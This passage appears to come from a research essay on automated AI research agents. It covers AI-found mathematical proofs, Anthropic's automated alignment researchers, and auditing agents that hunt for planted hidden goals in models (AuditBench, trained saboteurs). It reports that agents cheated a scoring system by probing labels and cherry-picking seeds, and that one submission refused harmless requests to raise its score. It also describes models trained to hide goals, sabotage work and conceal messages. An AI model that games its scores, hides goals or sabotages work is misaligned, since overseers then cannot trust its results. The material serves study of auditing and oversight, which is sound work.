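The clearest cases of AI systems reaching unfamiliar ideas come from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Subhash Khot's conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation is computationally intractable. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had been trying to prove it for years.

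Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes Moshkovitz's first reactions to the AI's proof. Proofs in this area rely on special ways of encoding information, and specialists have a stock of them, such as the long code and the short code. The AI's proof uses neither. Moshkovitz wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test" through a strange recursive construction, and called it "alien craziness". Moshkovitz still suspected that a proof might exist using the half-space code, "which is natural". In this case, the human expert seems to have been more drawn to a familiar tool than the AI was.

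Some of the other results went against what experts believed. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer with the right source of yes-or-no answers could efficiently carry out any quantum operation. The AI proved that it could, which Aaronson calls the opposite of what most of them expected. Another result concerns how fast a computer can multiply two n × n tables of numbers. The time grows roughly as n^ω, and colleagues had often told Aaronson they were extremely confident that ω was 2. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI proved in November that ω is exactly 9/4. The fast algorithm, from October, uses a completely different approach from the previous record-holders.

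Moshkovitz reacted on the day of the release, when hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs. A closer reading may find codes related to the new one. A construction can also be new as a whole but made of ordinary parts, much as DreamCoder built a sorting program out of simpler routines, and recursion is a very ordinary part. Even so, a system limited to the combinations specialists were already trying would not have found this proof.

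### How much exact checking explains

AI systems find strange and correct ideas in mathematics, while agents doing machine-learning research fall back on known methods, perhaps because mathematics has an exact checker. The Unique Games proof comes with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof, even when the proof is far too long for people to check. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that another AI proof, which Levent Alpöge obtained with Anthropic's models, runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. That proof settles the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers, and would take about 200 days to read at one line per second without a break. With a checker like this, a system can try a great many unlikely ideas and discard the failures, so a bias towards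 the familiar increases the amount of computing needed. In fields that have no such checker, the same bias makes the results less accurate.

The argument has a simple mathematical core. Let p be the chance that a proposal is right, and f the chance that the checker accepts a wrong one. If the checker always accepts a right one, the chance that an accepted proposal is right is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

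With an exact checker, f is zero and every accepted proposal is right, however small p is. If the checker wrongly accepts one bad idea in a hundred and the generator proposes the right idea one time in twenty, 84% of accepted proposals are right. With the same checker, if the generator proposes the right idea only one time in a thousand, 9% are right. Making more proposals doesn't raise this share, because right and wrong acceptances increase in proportion. A checker that is good enough when the right answer is familiar can therefore be nearly useless when it is unfamiliar.

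Epoch's test shows that the compute needed for each measurement matters as well as the exactness of the score. The agents had an automatic score, but each measurement took a training run and was noisy. If a run took 30 GPU-hours, 3,000 GPU-hours would be enough for 100 proposals, and by the repeated-draw formula a one-in-a-thousand idea would have less than a 10% chance of appearing among them. The noise also increased f, because agents could get a useless method accepted by rerunning it.

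But this explanation doesn't fully account for the mathematical results. A list of 372 successes doesn't show how many proposals failed, and the argument depends on there being many failures. Repetition alone also can't get very far with a long proof. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and the system has an even chance of getting each one right. If it could check only the finished proof, it would need about 10^30 attempts on average. If it could check each step separately, it would need about 200. Lean does allow separate checks, but it verifies only that a step is true. The generator still has to judge whether the step is useful, and some person or system had to decide that the strange new code was worth building on.

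Exact checking may therefore matter more in training than in search. Developers can reinforce whatever passes the checker, over a huge number of problems, and so produce a model that finds good but unusual constructions fairly easily. However, Yue and colleagues disagreed with the ProRL team about whether reinforcement learning widens a model's range in this way. Comparing OpenAI's proofs with the work of Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol can't isolate the effect of the checker, because the systems also differ. Nor does the explanation cover TasteVal, where Opus 5.5 beat the experts with fewer experiments and no exact checker.

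The claim about accuracy fits the evidence better. The TabPFN agent drew a sweeping negative conclusion that nothing in its set-up could prove wrong. Its automated reviewers objected, but both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether those reviewers distinguish good papers from bad ones or reject everything. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

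Research on AI safety, which people would hand over to automated alignment researchers, is near this end of the scale. Anthropic, which develops Claude, built a benchmark called TASTE (unrelated to TasteVal) from experienced researchers' preferences between proposals for safety experiments. The team focused its 92 pairs on cases where people agree, but still estimates that a human researcher would agree with the benchmark's labels only 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even when researchers agree, they may be wrong, because they may share a taste for familiar kinds of experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote all the proposals, so the researchers could not choose one that the model would not have proposed.

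## Which methods automated alignment researchers try

Some alignment problems do have an automatic score. In 2026 Anthropic published two studies of agents working on such problems. These agents, called automated alignment researchers (AARs), proposed, ran and analysed the experiments themselves. Anthropic's researchers sorted the agents' methods into types, which makes the studies unusually good evidence of what such agents try. In both studies, agents working without guidance clustered around familiar methods, yet they outscored the people Anthropic compared them with.

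### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of weak-to-strong supervision. In this problem, a small, weak model labels some training data with many mistakes, and a larger model has to learn the task from those labels. The goal is for the larger model to perform better than the weak one. Future AI systems may similarly have to learn from people less capable than they are. In the main task, the models judged which of two chat responses was better.

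The score is "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the student's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000. In the example, a student with a PGR of 0.23 is right 64.6% of the time, and one with a PGR of 0.97 is right 79.4% of the time.

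The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some worked out correct labels by changing their answer to a single test question and checking whether the score rose. Others trained with many random seeds and kept the one that scored highest. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team disqualified the cheating it detected.

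Many of the agents' legitimate methods were simple. One trained the student first on the teacher's most confident labels and then on all of them, and achieved a PGR of 0.68. Another, which scored 0.75, kept the examples whose labels best matched how the strong model internally grouped similar texts. Wen and colleagues call the second method "alien", so the agents could come up with ideas that surprised specialists.

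### How widely the agents searched

Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents, because nine agents that all try the same thing are little more useful than one. In the directed team, each agent got a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data or using tools that examine a model's internal workings. The undirected team got no starting points.

To measure idea diversity, Claude sorted every idea into one of eleven families:

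- self-training
- ensembles
- distillation
- data filtering
- confidence weighting
- loss functions
- unsupervised elicitation
- curriculum
- model internals
- evolutionary methods
- other

The researchers then calculated the Shannon entropy of the team's spread at each moment:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of agents working in family i. If nine agents work in nine different families, every share is 1/9 and the entropy is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, the highest a team of nine can reach. If seven work on self-training and the other two each have a family to themselves, the entropy is

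(7/9) × log₂(9/7) + 2 × (1/9) × log₂ 9 ≈ 0.99 bits

Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally popular families that would have the same entropy. The team split 7-1-1 across three families is about as varied as one split evenly between two.

The undirected team quickly converged on a few families of methods, such as self-training, in which a model learns from labels it produced itself. The directed team kept trying a wider range of methods, improved faster and finished with a higher PGR. Even so, Anthropic reports that the undirected agents reached almost three times the human baseline, so their narrow search still produced useful methods.

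*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) notes that this comparison isolates the effect of the starting points, because the model, scoring and budget stayed the same. But the experiment had only one team of each type. Agents in a team also read each other's findings, so nine agents are not independent trials. The confidence bands on the entropy still come from resampling individual agents.

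During development, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas before running the experiments. The pool was heavily skewed towards directions such as self-training, and extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew without eliminating it. The agents' shared results can't have caused the skew, because there were none yet when Claude wrote the ideas. It more likely reflects what the model tends to propose, although the team describes its findings from this stage as preliminary.

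Agents that started from this pool also made much slower progress. Besides being skewed, the pool contained many ideas that sounded principled but didn't work. Agents that had committed to these ideas kept wasting compute on them after early failures, when they would otherwise have switched to other ideas.

### Moving the methods to new data

A method can score well because it suits one dataset. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' best methods from the chat task to mathematics and coding, adjusting only settings such as the learning rate. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much weaker for code.

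The team also tried one high-scoring method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how reliable each weak label is and combines it with the strong model's own opinion. It had a PGR of 0.78 on the original task, but in production it gained only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect that they extracted the model's opinions too crudely. They tried only one method, so the result is weak evidence about the others. They conclude that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they work with.

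### Ten alignment failures and 1,601 methods

A few months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents problems that researchers had already studied heavily. They chose ten kinds of model misbehavior, including deception, sycophancy (giving up a correct answer to agree with the user) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training). For each one, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix the behavior in a small open model.

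1. Four "librarian" agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey, with a recipe for each published method.
2. Five research agents read the survey and a leaderboard of results so far. Each picked a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring model checked the code, rejecting methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.
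4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored it.
5. The agent posted the result and began again in a fresh session, for up to 48 hours.

The score covered three to five benchmarks per failure. On each benchmark, it measured the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method had closed:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

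The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 40% of the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 40%, while one that closes 90% on two and none on the third scores zero. This discourages agents from improving one benchmark and ignoring the others.

The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success). They also beat the untrained models on benchmarks the agents had never seen. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap on automated audits, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 could only write training data in this trial, not propose new training methods.

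The agents tried 1,601 methods in the main experiment, and for most failures they settled on one kind of method. For sycophancy, 98% of methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a technique published in 2023. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to make a preferred answer more likely than a rejected one. The literature on each failure already favoured these approaches.

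The agents varied their techniques across the ten failures. Of the 220 methods that relied mainly on self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, about 212 were for sycophancy. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, the agents began with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and switched to preference optimisation around the midpoint because it performed better.

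The percentages also depend on how broadly one defines a method. The 98% figure comes from sorting methods into just five types of training. Within the dominant type, 74% of the sycophancy methods added activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal representations to push it away from a behaviour. When the researchers sorted each failure's methods into seven to ten families drawn from the literature on that failure, the average entropy stayed near half its maximum. With nine families, half the maximum is 1.58 bits, the entropy of an even split among three families. Teams varied widely around this average. Most eventually settled on one mechanism, but those working on privacy, hallucination and reward hacking kept exploring.

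### How the agents compared with human researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety, who had up to eight hours per idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The team implemented every idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. It closed 67% of the gap on jailbreaks, compared with 10% for the best human idea, and 26% on sycophancy, compared with 12%. The margin was smaller on deception, where Anthropic put the agents' best score 20% above the best human one. On three failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the checks on the model's general abilities.

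The comparison was far from equal, because people submitted a written idea and never saw its results, while the agents repeatedly tested and revised theirs. A version of the paper with a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), describes the human methods as "one-shot". The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which inflates it much as the reruns inflated scores in Epoch AI's test.

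The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea, and 14.5 hours on jailbreaks. This suggests that much of their advantage came from testing and revising, as we would expect if their initial ideas were ordinary. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method shared a core mechanism of training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it does without it.

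Human ideas might still have been more original, so three Claude models with web search rated ideas from 1 to 100 on how much they differed from published work and how surprising a researcher would find them.

| | Difference from published work | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas (30) | 45 | 42 |
| Agents' typical ideas (30) | 37 | 33 |
| Agents' winning methods (7) | 42 | 36 |

On average, people's ideas were somewhat more novel than the agents' typical ideas and slightly more novel than the agents' winning methods, though seven winners are too few for a reliable comparison. The pattern did not hold for two failures. The winning methods scored 39 for surprise on sycophancy, compared with 36 for the human ideas, and 42 on power seeking, compared with 41, though the power-seeking comparison rests on a single human idea. On the judges' scale, 21 to 40 means an obvious combination of standard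 techniques and 41 to 60 means a sensible but less obvious adaptation, so neither people nor agents proposed anything radical. The judges also came from the same model family as the agents, so the two may share biases about which ideas are surprising.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) found that agents were far more likely to agree with published human papers about what to study, and why, than about how to study it. Chen and colleagues' agents stayed closer to the literature, perhaps because the researchers had chosen the problem in advance and given them a survey of published solutions.

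### Why assigned directions helped in only one study

Giving agents different starting points raised scores in the weak-to-strong study but not in the study of alignment failures. Chen and colleagues first gave 30 runs a human idea to start from and let another 30 choose their own direction, and the two groups scored about the same. They then ran a more detailed experiment on jailbreaks, in which teams of five agents received either no human idea, one idea to share, or five different ideas. They repeated each setup seven times.

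Teams with five different ideas started out more varied, with an entropy of 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for teams that shared one idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, all three types of team were near 0.4 bits, out of a possible 3. The researchers calculated entropy over eleven methods at a time. If ten of those methods are from one family and one is from another, the entropy is 0.44 bits. The teams' scores were too close to tell apart, although teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead.

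The jailbreak experiment varied only where the agents started, while the directed agents in the weak-to-strong study stayed varied, so the jailbreak result leaves open whether lasting diversity would have helped. The jailbreak agents also had good reason to abandon the ideas they were given. Chen and colleagues gave them specific methods to implement faithfully, whereas Wen and colleagues' starting points were vague enough to accommodate many methods. Even the best human idea for jailbreaks closed only a tenth of the gap.

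The studies also tackled different problems. Most established methods for weak-to-strong supervision had a PGR of around 0.2, so a team that stuck to them could miss much better ones. For jailbreaks, published remedies already worked fairly well once the agents had refined and combined them. When a familiar method is close to the best available, several agents working on it may do as well as several agents spread across worse ones. The studies also used different versions of Claude, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time. The positive result comes from a single pair of teams, so luck may explain part of it.

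Narrowing can lower scores on other kinds of task. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, found that separate runs of the same agent on the same task often got stuck at quite different scores, even with much more computing. Each run seemed to stay in one region of possible solutions, which they call an "idea basin". To fix this, they periodically copy the agent into several parallel versions that keep the files but start with an empty conversation, then continue from the version that scores highest. Across 13 long research and engineering tasks, this improved the average score by 44.4% over choosing the best of several ordinary runs with the same total computing.

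Clearing the conversation is probably not enough by itself, because Chen and colleagues' agents also started every attempt in a fresh session and still converged. The agents carried over a file of what they had tried, along with the shared survey and leaderboard.

### What pulls the agents together

The survey is an obvious possible explanation. Every agent on a team read the same recipes before proposing anything, so even agents with quite different tendencies might have converged on the methods the survey described. The language model's tendencies, which training may have narrowed, could produce the same pattern, since the model learned from the same kind of literature that the survey covers.

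Chen and colleagues tested the system on sycophancy with parts removed one at a time. When agents had no internet access, those with a survey prepared in advance closed 29.4% of the gap, and those without one closed 20.7%. The survey therefore seems to help, though it may also narrow the search. But each condition was run only once, and repeated runs of the same condition differed by more than the conditions did. The comparison also covered only scores, so it doesn't show whether agents without the survey tried a wider range of methods. Testing that would require running several teams with the survey and several without it, then measuring the diversity of their methods.

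Sharing results may also make agents converge. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), two agents first explored differently, then converged on the same underlying model as the leaderboard showed it winning. Their search broadened again when the system's "diversity budgets" pushed them to explore. But sharing doesn't always make a team converge, since Wen and colleagues' directed agents shared their findings and stayed diverse. Sharing also has benefits. In Chen and colleagues' single-run comparison, removing the forum and leaderboard lowered the score from 23.3% to 17.1%.

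It makes sense for agents to converge on methods that score well if the score accurately measures whether a method works. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) warns that agents may come to try only changes that reliably raise the score, even when the underlying system has not improved. A team's agreement on a method would then be evidence that the method raises the score, and only indirect evidence that it works.

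### Forcing the agents to be novel

If familiar methods are holding agents back, rejecting those methods should help. Chen and colleagues reran the search on sycophancy and power seeking with a filter that let agents train a method only if Claude Sonnet 5 rated it above 60 for surprise. Agents could resubmit as often as they liked. The last column describes how the winning method did under Petri, an auditing tool in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour over a conversation and a judge rates the result.

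| | Surprise of the winner, without and with the filter | Gap closed on benchmarks, without and with | Audit result with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 39 and 64 | 23% and 34% | Worse |
| Power seeking | 42 and 66 | 41% and 41% | Much safer |

When the filter ruled out ordinary methods, the agents proposed more surprising ones. As with the requests for several jokes or several concepts at once, the model could produce unusual ideas that it had seldom offered. The unusual methods also matched or beat the usual winners on the benchmarks.

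It is less clear whether the novel methods were better, because the benchmarks and audits disagreed. On sycophancy, the novel method scored higher on the benchmarks but did worse in the audits, where it was barely safer than the untrained model. The benchmark gain could easily be chance, given how much repeated runs varied. On power seeking, the benchmarks showed no difference, while the audits strongly favoured the novel method. In neither case would benchmark scores alone have been enough to pick the method that did better in the audits.

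### What convergence costs, with and without a score

For well-studied problems with a good automatic score, convergence seems to do little harm. When Chen and colleagues limited agents working on sycophancy to supervised fine-tuning, the agents closed no more than 6% of the gap, however much freedom they had over the training data. Allowing one form of self-distillation raised this to 18.7%, and removing all restrictions raised it to 26.4%. The agents had converged on an approach that was much better than the most common alternative, though this experiment can't rule out an even better method that they never tried.

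Diversity also had no clear relationship with progress. On average, teams made about 80% of their eventual improvement in the first quarter of a run, when some were trying a wider range of ideas than they would later. But most searches improve fastest at the start, however diverse they are, because the easy gains are still there.

The later, more concentrated part of the search may have improved safety less than one would expect from the benchmark scores. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard for deception, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in a document, the middle method improved the score by 6.2 points and the winner by 6.6. The audits covered only two failures, with four methods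 each, so this is weak evidence that the final benchmark gains didn't carry over to the audits.

Models trained with each of the ten winning methods scored lower on following precise instructions, and for five of the failures the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. Each drop passed the check, which could reliably detect only losses of more than about 11 to 13 points. If the changes were noise and the tests were independent, the chance of seeing ten drops out of ten would be about one in a thousand. The tests weren't fully independent, because several of the failures used the same small model, but the pattern still suggests a real loss that no single test was sensitive enough to establish.

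The score also has to cover enough of the problem. In another experiment, three teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark. All of them improved their scores on it, but their winning methods made almost no difference on average on tests they had not seen. When agents worked on a larger model with audits as the score, the highest-scoring submission closed more than twice as much of the gap as the best accepted one, partly by refusing harmless requests. The researchers had foreseen this shortcut and added a check for it, so they rejected the submission.

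Neither study shows how agents behave without such a score. When supervised fine-tuning fell behind on jailbreaks, the leaderboard gave the agents a reason to switch methods. A team investigating whether a model has hidden goals would have no comparable score showing that its first method was a poor choice, and its five agents might agree only because they had read the same survey and shared the same habits. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and cite the argument that human reviewers could miss errors in research that is harder to supervise.

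## Agents that infer what another model is doing

Investigating a model's hidden goals has the same form as the puzzles about lists and number triples, although it has no leaderboard. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model, or some part of it, computes. Alignment auditors look for tendencies that a model's developers did not intend or do not know about. Both tasks are function induction in which the agent chooses the inputs and the hidden function is another model. Researchers can therefore test agents on cases where they already know the rule, as they can with the puzzles.

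### Functions with a hidden exception

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham et al., 2023) includes more than 2,000 functions built to imitate parts of neural networks. Some work on numbers or strings, like those in BBQ-Bench. Others work on words, such as one that gives a high score to anything connected with road transport and one that returns a country's capital. Some functions have an exception. The capital function might return "undefined" for countries in Asia, and a number function might return values close to a constant on one interval. An agent running on GPT-4 chose its own inputs and then described each function.

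The agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that such descriptions capture a function's overall behaviour but miss local details. Their headline scores don't separate the two, and an agent can pass without finding the exception. For a number function f, the agent's version g passes if

E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²] < 0.1

where E is the average over inputs from −128 to 128. Suppose f removes the minus sign from any negative number, except that it returns 64 for every input between 0 and 10. An agent that finds the main rule and misses the exception scores about 0.024, well inside the limit. The test for an altered capital function is similarly lenient, because only two of its ten questions concern the altered part.

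The agent did much better when it started with useful examples. In one version, it was given ten words and the function's outputs for them, and two of the words were related to the answer. Its success rate rose from 56% to 89% on functions that respond to a concept, and from 78% to 92% on factual relations such as capitals. Without these examples, the agent tended to start with words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't help identify a function that responds to arachnids. Schwettmann and colleagues describe the agents as "limited by breadth of search". On the concept functions, GPT-4 also scored 89% when it saw the ten examples and ran no tests, so the agent's own tests did not improve its score once it had a useful example.

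### Later interpretability agents

Those results are dated, but later agents have had related problems. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) planted quirks in 130 image-recognition models. One model, for example, recognises birds more confidently when they are on a beach. Their agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated and edited pictures to find what each model relied on. It then checked its conclusion on new pictures with and without the suspected feature, and started again if the scores didn't differ as predicted. These repeated checks steadily improved its conclusions.

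Some of the quirks came in matched pairs, such as one apron detector that responds more strongly when a woman is wearing the apron and another that responds more strongly when a man is. The two rules are equally complex and differ mainly in how often the combination of garment and wearer occurs in the world. The agent's descriptions predicted a model's behaviour less well when the combination was unusual. Li and colleagues think this is probably because the language model's priors narrowed its hypotheses. The image generator may also contribute, because it can draw rare scenes badly.

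The agent also tended to stop too soon. It identified both features in four of the five models that required two together, such as a bench that was wooden and on a beach, but in only one of the five models for which either feature was enough. Its check would often fail to expose this mistake. If the agent concludes that the model relies on wood, it will test metal benches, and few of those pictures will happen to show a beach. The metal benches therefore get low scores, as the agent predicted, even though its explanation leaves out the beach.

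Published research is a less reliable standard for grading these agents than planted quirks. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 explain parts of language models that human experts had already analysed. The agent's explanations seemed competitive with the experts', but Claude could recite one of the published analyses from memory, down to the individual components, and could guess something close to others without running an experiment. Its scores fell when the researchers heavily scrambled the experimental results, so it wasn't relying only on memory. The experts' answers were also open to doubt. They had labelled one component as attending to the previous token, but in a wider test it attended most to that token in only 42% of cases.

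### One hidden goal and many investigators

Auditing researchers avoid this problem by planting the fault themselves. Anthropic trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, which score answers during training on human ratings. The model learned 52 behaviours that serve this goal and learned to keep the goal secret. Four teams of people then investigated it without knowing what was wrong, and three found the goal.

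In 2025 Anthropic gave the same challenge to an AI agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single investigation succeeded 13% of the time and that agents struggled with "fixating on early hypotheses". Running many investigations in parallel and having another agent pool the findings raised the success rate to 42%.

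If the investigations were independent and the pooling agent always recognised a correct answer, four would be enough to reach that figure:

1 − (1 − 0.13)^4 ≈ 0.43

If the investigations were independent, at least one in ten would succeed 75% of the time. So if Anthropic pooled ten or more, either the investigations tended to make the same mistakes or the pooling agent passed over some correct answers. Both success rates may also be somewhat inflated, because Anthropic used this challenge while developing the agent.

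### Fifty-six models with something to hide

One planted goal can't show which kinds of fault agents miss. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. The behaviours include flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. The team made four versions of each, for a total of 56 models, in two steps:

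1. They trained half of the models on 6,000 conversations, of which 3,000 demonstrated the behaviour. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents about researchers observing the behaviour in PRISM-4.
2. They used another model to extract confessions, rewrote the replies to remove anything revealing, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. For half of the models, the training also penalised the original confessions.

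The second step mattered because models trained on documents had previously confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, as Sheshadri and colleagues reported when they released the benchmark.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many varied openings, each of which the target continued as plain text, outside its role as an assistant. The gain came mostly from target models trained on documents. On those trained on conversations and penalised for confessing, none of the 12 tools beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

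*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a later tool, a small add-on that makes the target model report its own behaviours. The researchers trained it using hundreds of models in which they had planted known behaviours. An agent with the add-on succeeded on 59% of AuditBench investigations, compared with 53% for the next-best tool tested. With the add-on, a replica of Anthropic's model with the hidden goal reported 16 of the 52 behaviours but never stated the goal that connected them.

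### Missing evidence and missing hypotheses

Some audits failed because the agent never saw the behaviour. Flattery appears in nearly every reply, but a preference for Russia's interests appears only in certain policy discussions, and ordinary questions often failed to trigger it. The success of the best tool also suggests that many agents lacked evidence. Yet agents that had to write the openings themselves did no better than with conversation alone. In two thirds of these investigations they never used the tool, although they could have collected more evidence with it.

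In other cases, the agent had evidence but didn't form the right hypothesis. For a target model that fakes programming solutions, one tool showed that the model's internal activity was related to "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". Agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but didn't check whether the model's programs merely reproduced the expected test answers. Another model became far more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Some agents read summaries that described this directly, but mistook it for sycophancy, a much more familiar fault. Sheshadri and colleagues give these as examples and don't count how many failures had each cause.

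Those summaries came from Petri, the automated auditing tool, whose standard scenarios mostly give a model opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. Agents that read them asked the target about a third as many questions of their own as agents that didn't. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which the other agents almost never raised. They noticed that a model deferred to users who were wrong in 41 of 64 investigations, up from 17, but noticed that a model withheld information to protect animals in only 37 of 64, down from 60. Their overall success rate fell to 30.9%. FIND's starting examples had helped because they included something related to the answer, whereas Petri's summaries often directed agents to other behaviors.

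An auditor can also notice bad behaviour in individual conversations but miss it in its overall assessment. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three Claude models to sabotage Anthropic's work without teaching them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless models. The automated auditor almost always identified the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but its overall reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A researcher who read the most suspicious conversations classified all five models correctly. Averages can easily hide a rare fault. If 20 of 2,000 conversations score 9 for bad behaviour and the rest score 2, the average is only 2.07.

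### What a clean audit means

One of the models in AuditBench gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Suppose an agent suspects flattery. It poses as a student with a weak essay, and the model criticises the essay fairly. The agent then tries a bad poem and an unrealistic business plan, with the same result. It accurately reports that it found no flattery. Testing more essays this way wouldn't change the report, because the agent never varies the user's employer.

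Agents rarely found this behaviour through conversation alone. Another tool had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the imaginary users often mentioned that they worked at Anthropic. This gave agents the idea to compare how the model treated people from different companies, and they found the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

How much a clean report should reassure anyone depends on how often the audit misses the fault in question. Let p be the probability of the fault before the audit, and m the probability that the audit misses it when it is there. If the audit never reports a fault that isn't there, then

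P(fault | clean report) = p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

Using conversation alone, AuditBench's agent missed the animal-welfare behaviour in 4 of 64 investigations. For one version of a model that argues against AI regulation, it missed the behaviour in 15 of 16. If each behaviour had a 10% chance of being present, one clean report would lower that chance to 0.7% for the first behaviour but only to 9.4% for the second. If none of the tests could trigger a fault, the agent would always miss it, and a clean report would leave the chance at 10%.

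A clean audit is evidence against the faults that its tests would probably have revealed, but it doesn't show that the model has no faults. The average success rate of audits is also a poor guide to whether they would find a particular fault.

False alarms also matter, but AuditBench can't measure them because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent always submits guesses. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) lets its auditor answer that a model has no hidden behaviour. It also warns the auditor that many behaviours appear only in specific kinds of task and can't show up in answers to auditing questions. But it tells the auditor to commit to the most likely behaviour even when the evidence is weak, which could encourage false alarms.

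### What planted faults can measure

Planting faults lets researchers measure m, which would otherwise be a guess, by counting how many the audit misses. They can repeat the same test as often as they like because an agent can start afresh each time, whereas a human team would remember the answer. An audit with a measured miss rate of 6% for a certain fault provides evidence about that fault, which is the main reply to anyone who concludes from the student's essay that audits are worthless.

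The measured rate applies only to faults like those that someone thought to plant. These can be strange. For example, AuditBench includes a model that defends the dignity of inanimate objects and another that hides messages about AI welfare in data it writes for training other models. But these behaviours also differ in how often they appear, so the results can't show how much strangeness alone makes a fault harder for an agent to find. The apron detectors provide a cleaner comparison, though only for image models.

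Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, because brief training on one behaviour can leave clear traces inside a model. Shenoy and colleagues found some evidence of a related difference in tests of two behaviours. The model described them in 22% and 26% of its answers when they were planted on top of the model used to train the add-on, but in 8% and 10% when they were already in that starting model. Faults that arise during a model's main training may be more like the second case.

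AuditBench contained an accidental fault. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model read 11,060 of the investigations and look for any odd behaviour other than the one planted in the target model. In 20.3% of them, the target finished its reply and then wrote the user's next message as well. This happened because the training data sometimes had a user's message where the assistant's should have been. The team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. An agent that reported this fault would have received no credit on the benchmark, because the fault was not the planted behaviour.

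Auditing agents have also found behaviour in released models that nobody planted for them to find. One of Anthropic's agents noticed several unusual tendencies in Claude 4, including what the company called a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. But nobody knows which faults the agents missed in Claude 4, so these discoveries can't be used to calculate a miss rate.

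## What shared biases do to a safety assessment

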